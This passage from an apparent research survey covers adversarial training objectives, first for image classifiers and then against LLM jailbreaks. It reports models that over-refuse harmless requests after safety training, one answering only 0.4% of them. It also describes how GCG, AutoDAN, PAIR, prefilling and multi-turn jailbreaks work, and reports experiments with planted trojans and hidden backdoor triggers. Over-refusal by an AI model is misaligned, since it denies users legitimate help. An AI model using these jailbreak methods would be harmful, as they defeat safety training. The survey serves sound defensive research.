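At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training and PGD training have nearly the same robust accuracy under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. At the last checkpoint, BETA leads by 44.12% to 42.62%. Its true lead there is probably larger, and may be closer to 4.7 points, because the PGD-trained network scored only 39.45% under 40-step PGD, and a network can't be more robust than its lowest score suggests. APGD ought to be the stronger attack, but both the PGD-trained network and MART scored higher under it than under 40-step PGD.

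Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint, removes nearly all of this advantage and requires far less computation than BETA. BETA's clean accuracy is then 1.7 points higher than that of PGD training, with about the same robust accuracy. The 20-step version of BETA is 0.9 points more accurate under APGD than PGD training, but it takes 180 attack passes per image instead of 10 and has lower clean accuracy.

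The baselines were also weak. The TRADES network in the table had 43.34% accuracy under APGD alone, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues' 18-layer TRADES network had 48.75% under all of AutoAttack. Jia and colleagues' 18-layer PGD-trained network had 53.15% under ten-step PGD, compared with 46.74% in these experiments. These experiments don't show whether BETA would add less to a better training recipe or just as much.

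A shortage of training images is at least as plausible a cause of robust overfitting as maximizing the wrong loss, which is the cause Robey and colleagues conclude is responsible. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 plus 50 million synthetic images and tested the last checkpoint. Robust accuracy rose from 71.31% after 2,000 epochs to 72.52% after 6,000. In Robey and colleagues' table, the TRADES network's accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by nearly 5 points between its best and last checkpoints. Robust overfitting can therefore occur with 50,000 images and be absent with many more, even when the losses come from the same family. BETA may still help where data are scarce.

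### Does BETA avoid gradient masking?

These results seem to conflict with Gowal and colleagues' finding that training on a margin attack produced gradient masking. If the masking occurred because their attack ran a single, narrow search, BETA should avoid it by searching for each class separately.

The published tests can't confirm this. Robey and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other researchers' models but give no full AutoAttack score for the networks they trained. Their only class-by-class test of those networks is ten-step BETA, the attack BETA-AT trains against. The missing score matters because AutoAttack exposed the weakness of max-margin training mainly by targeting each wrong class separately.

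The accuracy of the ten-step version of BETA varies by less than a point across the three iterative attacks, so there is no clear warning sign in the available numbers. The 20-step version's accuracy falls by almost 4 points between PGD and APGD, but TRADES's accuracy falls by more than 4, so the drop doesn't point to a problem specific to BETA.

A direct test would be to train one architecture three times with cross-entropy as the outer loss. The attack would maximize cross-entropy in the first run, the margin with a single search in the second, and the margin with nine searches in the third. All three networks would then be evaluated with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, using many restarts. If only the single-search network were less robust, the cause would be the narrow search. If both margin networks were less robust, the cause would be the margin itself or its mismatch with the outer loss.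 One version of the experiment should also give the second and third runs equal computation, since otherwise nine searches could do better just by trying more perturbations.

### Which losses are consistent with robust error

Even with a perfect attacker, minimizing the defender's loss may not minimize its error. Statisticians call a loss consistent with an error measure if driving the loss to its lowest possible value also drives the error to its lowest. (This differs from the consistency that Tramèr and colleagues required of an attack's loss.) Calibration, a weaker requirement, applies the same condition to each input separately. In ordinary classification, the two requirements are equivalent for standard losses, and cross-entropy meets both.

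Robey and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues (2020) and Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that for linear models no convex loss is calibrated for robust error, although some nonconvex losses are. A loss is convex if its curve never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. The standard cross-entropy loss is convex in the score, so the claim applies to it. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim and extended the analysis beyond linear models.

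To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose an input is equally likely to have the label +1 or −1, and two models each predict the sign of their score. Within the perturbation limit, the first model's score is always 0.5, while the second's varies from −0.01 to 0.01.

| | Score always 0.5 | Score from −0.01 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average worst-case cross-entropy | 0.724 | 0.698 |
| Robust error | 50% | 100% |

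The first model always predicts +1 and is wrong half the time. The attacker can make the second model wrong every time by choosing the sign opposite to the label. Yet the second model has the lower loss. As its range shrinks towards zero, its loss approaches the lowest possible value, log 2, while its robust error stays at 100%.

Separate objectives don't solve this problem. With two classes, the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy also maximizes the margin, so BETA-AT and standard adversarial training are minimized by the same model. Robey and colleagues correct only the attacker's objective and leave the consistency of the whole method to future work. They also say that TRADES is not calibrated, because of its divergence term. It is unclear how much any of this matters for photographs, since few are equally likely to belong to either of two classes.

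### Reflected and hybrid losses

Mianjy and Arora's reflected loss also belongs to the two-class setting. If m is the margin loss, cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(m)), and its reflection is

−log(1 + exp(−m))

Dividing this quantity by log 2 and adding 1 gives a lower bound on the error, so the model must be wrong whenever that bound is positive.

Both losses rise with m, so the same perturbation maximizes both, and PGD takes the same steps on both. Their gradients differ in size because cross-entropy's is scaled by 1 − p_y and the reflected loss's by p_y. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.99, those factors are 0.01 and 0.99, so the reflected loss has a large gradient where cross-entropy is nearly flat. This matters for methods whose step length depends on the size of the gradient. Robey and colleagues report that the approach improved robustness, though their work focuses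 on binary classification.

The attacker can also change the loss partway through the search. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tests three such hybrids. Variant A uses cross-entropy to compute the initial gradient of an APGD attack and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) for the later steps. Variant B reverses the order. Variant A+ adds a few preliminary steps that push away from the tenth-ranked class, until the choice of that class stabilizes.

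The table shows robust accuracy on wide 28-layer networks, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The times are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 | 272 |
| DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 | 276 |
| Variant B | 69.55 | 43.01 | 36.45 | 274 |
| Variant A | 67.67 | 39.00 | 31.44 | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 38.94 | 31.40 | 275 |
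| Targeted DLR | 67.29 | 38.81 | 31.28 | 1,938 |

Variant A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack on all three, and on CIFAR-10 it took about one seventh of the time. The order of the losses clearly matters. Cross-entropy depends on every wrong class, which seems to give a good starting direction, and the ratio then concentrates on the leading wrong class. A+ first raises the true logit relative to the tenth-ranked one, which an ordinary margin attack would never do.

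Al-Najjar and Jelasity used these losses only to test trained networks. A hybrid that nearly matches nine separate searches with the compute of one would be an obvious replacement for BETA in training. But it might not work well there, since the margin attack was also good for testing and proved poor for training.

### The losses behind the leading image models

The strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers are not trained with separate margin objectives. In April 2026, a 2024 network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack ranked first on RobustBench for perturbations of 8/255. The ranking had no entries from 2025 or 2026 and none for BETA-AT.

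Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained that network with the TRADES loss and ten PGD steps. In the main text, they write the attack in its general form with cross-entropy, whereas Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES attack maximizes KL divergence. Wu and colleagues also used ten-step TRADES. Their vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, reached 74.97% in their own AutoAttack test, the highest figure among these models. The leading recipes therefore use an attack from 2017 or 2019.

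Most of the progress since then has come from changes other than the loss. Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES network scores 53.08% in the ranking, and the score has since risen by over 20 points without a new kind of loss. Comparisons that change fewer things at once help show how much each change contributed. All figures are AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
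|---|---|---|---|
| Extra images, same method and 70-layer network | 57.20 | 65.88 | 8.68 |
| Larger network, more and better synthetic images | 70.69 | 73.71 | 3.02 |
| Larger transformer, five times as many epochs | 71.31 | 74.97 | 3.66 |
| Modified KL loss, 28-layer network | 67.31 | 67.73 | 0.42 |
| Added features from an image generator, 28-layer network | 67.31 | 67.86 | 0.55 |

The first row compares two networks by Gowal and colleagues. The second compares Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an earlier record holder whose training method they followed. The synthetic images in this comparison came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. The last row comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which also reports a gain of 0.55 points on CIFAR-100.

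Data can have an even larger effect. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Under 40-step PGD, it scored 56.85% with CIFAR-10 alone, 62.63% when a tenth of the images were synthetic and 73.77% when nine tenths were. They also used strong label smoothing, which had inflated PGD scores in earlier work. But raising the smoothing from 0 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 70.52% to 70.98%, so smoothing can't account for much of the result.

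The attacker's objective may still matter, since few groups have tried new objectives at this scale and the modified KL loss in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. But a new objective would have to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by several points to match the gains from data, and no result so far suggests an improvement that large. BETA would also require extra computation that could otherwise go toward achieving those gains.

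Extra images explain less of the strong results on ImageNet, where *VanillaBench* finds that 29 of the 30 robust models it lists use no additional training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) links those results to larger networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The versions of these networks described in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation and an attack of only three PGD steps.

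The best ImageNet figure in *VanillaBench*, 62.12%, calls for some caution because it comes from a Swin-L network with MeanSparse, a component that researchers add after training to suppress small variations in the network's features. On CIFAR-10, adding MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the component lowered it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking shows the same pattern, with the score falling from 44.78% to 42.25%.

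### Limits of scale and of the label

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far scale alone could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic data sets of different sizes and quality, then fitted the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With high-quality images, the best use of a budget increases N and D at roughly the same rate. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. They kept the TRADES loss throughout, so the forecast doesn't cover what a better training objective might achieve.

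Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack alters images so much that they no longer show the labelled class. AutoAttack made the researchers' best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong before the attack. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered versions, and by the researchers' criterion 727 of them no longer showed a recognizable example of the labelled class. In 39% of those cases, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy would be 79.49%. All three people were on the research team, so the exact count is uncertain.

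Preliminary results from the same work indicate that training attacks can create such images too. Cross-entropy and the margin both measure success against the original label, and both can be highest on an image that now shows something else. The model is then trained to give that image its original label, which is now wrong. A better search for the maximum of either loss would make this more common.

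## 2024 to 2026: the same choices in training language models

An image's label gives the one correct answer. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so any prompt has many acceptable answers and many bad ones. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training against jailbreaks usually starts from three texts: a harmful request x, a refusal y that the model should give, and a harmful answer h that it should not give.

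The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

log p(y | x) = Σ log p( next token of y | x and the earlier tokens of y )

### Three places to attack

The attacker can change the prompt itself by rewording it or adding tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the attacker can't move from one to another in small gradient steps and has to try many candidates. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) trains models on such prompts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) counts 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model for each R2D2 attack.

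Second, the attacker can change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input. Embeddings can vary continuously, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels, although the altered embeddings generally match no real token. Third, the attacker can change the hidden activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Training against this kind of attack is called latent adversarial training.

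In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) let the attacker edit the model's activations during training. Ordinary users can't do this, and the researchers say they aren't defending against anyone who can. They hope that failures that are hard to trigger through the prompt will be easier to trigger through the activations, where the network represents concepts more abstractly. However, the attacker can also reach internal states that no prompt produces.

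An attack's objective does not depend on where it acts. *MixAT* (2025) formulates attacks that reword the prompt and attacks that add tokens to it, and both maximize the log-probability of a harmful answer.

### Two objectives

Let δ be the perturbation, with a limit ε on its size. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the desired answer:

maximize over δ: −log p( y | x, δ )

A targeted attack raises the probability of the specified harmful answer:

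maximize over δ: log p( h | x, δ )

The two objectives can rank perturbations very differently. Suppose a model has only four possible answers to a harmful request, and the attacker can choose between perturbations A and B.

| | No attack | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal used in training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Refusal in other words | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
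| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Untargeted objective | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| Targeted objective | −4.61 | −4.61 | −0.80 |

The untargeted attacker picks A, which makes the model refuse in different words, while the targeted attacker picks B, which makes the harmful answer the most likely of the four. With images, any wrong class counted as an error, and targeted training tended to miss the ones that were easiest to reach. With text, most answers that differ from the training answer are harmless, so the case for choosing a target is much stronger.

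The untargeted objective needs only examples of good behaviour. This is an advantage when a developer doesn't know how a model might fail and so cannot write down h.

### Untargeted attacks on activations

Casper and colleagues used the untargeted objective for that reason. They used the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues but moved the perturbation from the input to one layer's activations.

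They tested it on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat. In the chat experiment, they first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, keywords that make it produce a fixed string of nonsense. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples alone while attacking the fourth of its 32 layers, and checked how well it forgot the undesirable text and the trojans. For comparison, they trained with attacks on the embeddings and with random changes to the activations. They ran the experiment on two sets of conversations.

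| | Anthropic-HH data | BeaverTails data |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting undesirable text | No clear difference | Activation attacks better |
| Forgetting trojans | Activation attacks better | Embedding attacks better |

Both columns cover the same eight trojans, so the choice of data alone reversed the result. In some runs, all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched. The gains were clearest on images, where training against activation attacks helped much more than training against pixel attacks when the tests used kinds of attack that neither had included. On text classification, the advantage was about 1%. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they suggested targeted attacks as the next step.

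### Targeted attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues took the targeted route through the embeddings. Their method, CAT, runs ten PGD steps to maximize log p(h | x, δ), then updates the weights to minimize

−log p( y | x, δ ) + log p( h | x, δ ) − log p( good answer | ordinary prompt )

The first term pulls the model towards the refusal y, the second pushes it away from the harmful answer h, and the third, computed without an attack, preserves its usefulness. The attacker directly opposes only the second term. A perturbation that makes h as likely as possible need not make y as unlikely as possible, so the condition in Danskin's theorem fails for the sum. Xhonneux and colleagues mention a separate attack for the first term but leave it to future work.

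A second version, CAPO, has no third term. It trains the model to prefer y to h by a fixed amount more than the original model does, rather than widening the gap indefinitely. The fixed target also keeps the model close to the original.

The table shows how often three attacks obtained harmful answers, in percent. GCG searches for tokens to add to the prompt, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. The last two columns give the percentage of harmless requests answered and a score out of 10 for conversation quality.

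| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
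| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |

(Xhonneux and colleagues' table labels the third row CAPO, but their text and settings point to CAT. They also give R2D2's PAIR figure as 40% in the text.)

R2D2 trains on GCG attacks and stops them completely, but PAIR still succeeds against it more than half the time. Testing a model only with the attack it was trained on can therefore overstate its robustness. CAT never trains on real altered prompts, so its robustness to GCG transferred from a different kind of attack. On Mistral and Phi-3, little of that robustness extended to PAIR. Training the same way without attacks gave no protection, so the gain came from the attacks.

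CAT needs much less computation than R2D2. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model instead of 2,570, and a complete training run took about 700 times fewer passes.

Each test used 40 prompts, so one prompt changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points. To rule out gradient masking, they showed that embedding attacks with no size limit always succeed, but feature scattering had passed the same check and still turned out to be masked. The results with real prompts are better evidence against gradient masking, because those attacks search differently from the training attack.

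In CAPO training, a single attack step lowered GCG's success on the Gemma model by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. This seems odd because one-step training often collapsed on image models. However, revealing that collapse took a stronger version of the attack used in training, so GCG may not detect a similar collapse here, if one occurred.

The main hidden drawback of this early work was that models refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests with a certain grammatical form, whether or not they were harmful. Ordinary benchmarks missed this because their questions lack the formatting that marks a conversation. With that formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 general-knowledge questions, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the CAPO version of Phi-3 refused 2.

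### Targeted attacks on activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combined the two ideas. For jailbreaks, their attacker alters the activations at the prompt's tokens in four layers and maximizes

log p( h | x, δ ) + log( 1 − p( y | x, δ ) )

The first term is the targeted objective and the second is a form of the untargeted one, so "targeted" training here uses both. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize the same loss with the two answers exchanged, −log p(y | x, δ) − log(1 − p(h | x, δ)), plus a term for ordinary conversations.

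The attacker's terms rise and fall with the model's. But like Mianjy and Arora's reflected loss, they stay steep when the model is nearly certain to refuse, so the attacker still gets a strong signal.

The version for backdoors (also called trojans) matches the reflected loss exactly. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. If m measures how far the model prefers the harmful answer, training adjusts the weights to minimize log(1 + exp(m)), and the attacker maximizes −log(1 + exp(−m)). With only two answers to compare, the same perturbation maximizes both expressions.

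The table below gives Sheshadri and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, in percent. "Refusal training" uses the same pairs of answers without an attack. The last column shows results for training that adds attacks on both embeddings and activations. A prefilling attack writes the start of the model's answer.

| | Original | Refusal training | With attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
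| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG. The adversarial part helped most against PAIR, where refusal training had made the model worse. It took nine times as much computation as refusal training and lowered the general knowledge score by 2.6 points. The last column adds two kinds of attack at once, so we can't tell from it how much attacking the activations contributed. The automatic grader was also unreliable. After checking by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful had not succeeded.

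Their most direct test of the objective used an untargeted attacker, which only steers the model away from good answers. Compared with a targeted attacker, it gave similar robustness under some attacks and much worse robustness under others. That supports choosing a target, at least when developers know in advance which failure they want to prevent.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models that answered harmfully when a hidden trigger was present. They did not know the triggers and had only a separate collection of harmful text to use as the attack's target. A scoring model then rated the answers given when the trigger was present, with higher scores for safer answers. On four of the five models, scores ranged from −8.7 to −1.3 after DPO alone and from 0.0 to 2.8 after DPO with targeted attacks. The attack therefore worked with a target that only resembled the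 exact failure.

They had less success with unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. Here the attacker maximizes the probability of the text to be forgotten. After brief retraining on two examples, models trained this way still recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on dangerous biology and cyber questions, compared with 74.7% for models unlearned without the attack.

### An attacker that writes prompts

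Reinforcement learning can train a second language model to write attack prompts that someone could send, which attacks on embeddings and activations never produce. A strategy network learned to set up attacks on images in the same way. Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses a single model as both attacker and defender and updates it from both roles during training.

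In each round the attacker receives a seed request, half of them harmful and half harmless, and rewrites it. The defender answers the rewritten prompt. A judge model, WildGuard, then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender gains for a harmless answer and for refusing exactly when it should, and the attacker gets the opposite. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are:

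| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer, no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker can thus succeed by drawing out harm or by provoking a needless refusal. If only harm counted, a defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the seed's intent, to keep it from turning every harmless request into a harmful one. Both players earn a reward for following the required format.

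Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches equilibrium, the defender is safe on every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns zero. If the defender's answer to some prompt earned less than zero, the attacker could send that prompt every time and make the defender's overall result negative. The defender could then do better by always refusing, which contradicts the equilibrium. The proof covers safety only as the judge scores it, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The format rewards also mean that the real game is not quite zero-sum.

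A trained attacker can end up repeating one trick, as attacker networks for images sometimes did. Dong and colleagues countered this on images by rewarding the attacker for entropy. Self-RedTeam has no such reward and relies on varied seeds, private reasoning before each move, and above all a changing defender, because a trick stops earning reward once the defender learns to resist it. A single tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks against a fixed defender, but no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

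More varied attacks did not always produce a more robust defender. Removing the private reasoning made the attacks the least varied, yet the Qwen2.5-14B defender ended up about as safe. On the Llama models, the reasoning helped the defender avoid refusing harmless requests. Without it, the 8B model answered only 52.8% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

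Self-play, which trains the defender against an attacker that keeps learning, helped on one set of jailbreak prompts. Attacks from that set succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On another set, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same rate, 10.4% and 10.6%. In Liu and colleagues' runs without ordinary conversations, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

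These tests use prompts written in advance. Liu and colleagues also ran three attacks that adapt to the model, and used judges other than WildGuard, the judge used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with that judge. The figures are success rates in percent, before and after training.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
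| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation, while Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single prompt. All three models also show the gain against X-Teaming, but its attacks still succeed most of the time. Rewarding an attacker only for the next answer does not train it to set up an attack over several turns.

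### What later tests did to the earlier gains

By 2026, the targeted objective had become standard in this area. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses it to define training on embeddings, with the attacker maximizing the probability of the harmful answer. Most follow-up methods change something other than the objective. *MixAT* adds attacks on real tokens to those on embeddings, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to CAT's. *MULBERE*, by Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, extends targeted latent training to jailbreaks in many languages, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to make training more efficient.

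Liu and colleagues applied targeted latent training to two newer models. It still almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced the models' helpfulness more than it had in earlier tests. The table shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | Targeted latent training | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4 | 0.4 | 94.8 |
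| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8 | 55.2 | 96.4 |

A model that answers only 0.4% of such harmless requests refuses almost all of them, so its resistance to jailbreaks means very little. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured a 99.8% answer rate on Llama-3-8B. Their test may have been easier, because they had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted refusals by searching for set phrases. But the difference in tests can hardly explain the whole gap.

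Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and tuning may explain part of the collapse. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that their own method is sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), which also proposes an alternative, also warns that latent adversarial training can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

The objective may explain the refusals. In latent training, every attacked example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the attacker can push the activations into states that no harmful prompt would produce. Some of those states may resemble the ones that harmless requests produce, and the model learns to refuse there too. Only the objective's term for ordinary conversations counteracts this, and no attacker alters those conversations. Self-RedTeam's attacker does use harmless requests, because it gets a higher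 reward when the defender refuses one than when the defender answers it.
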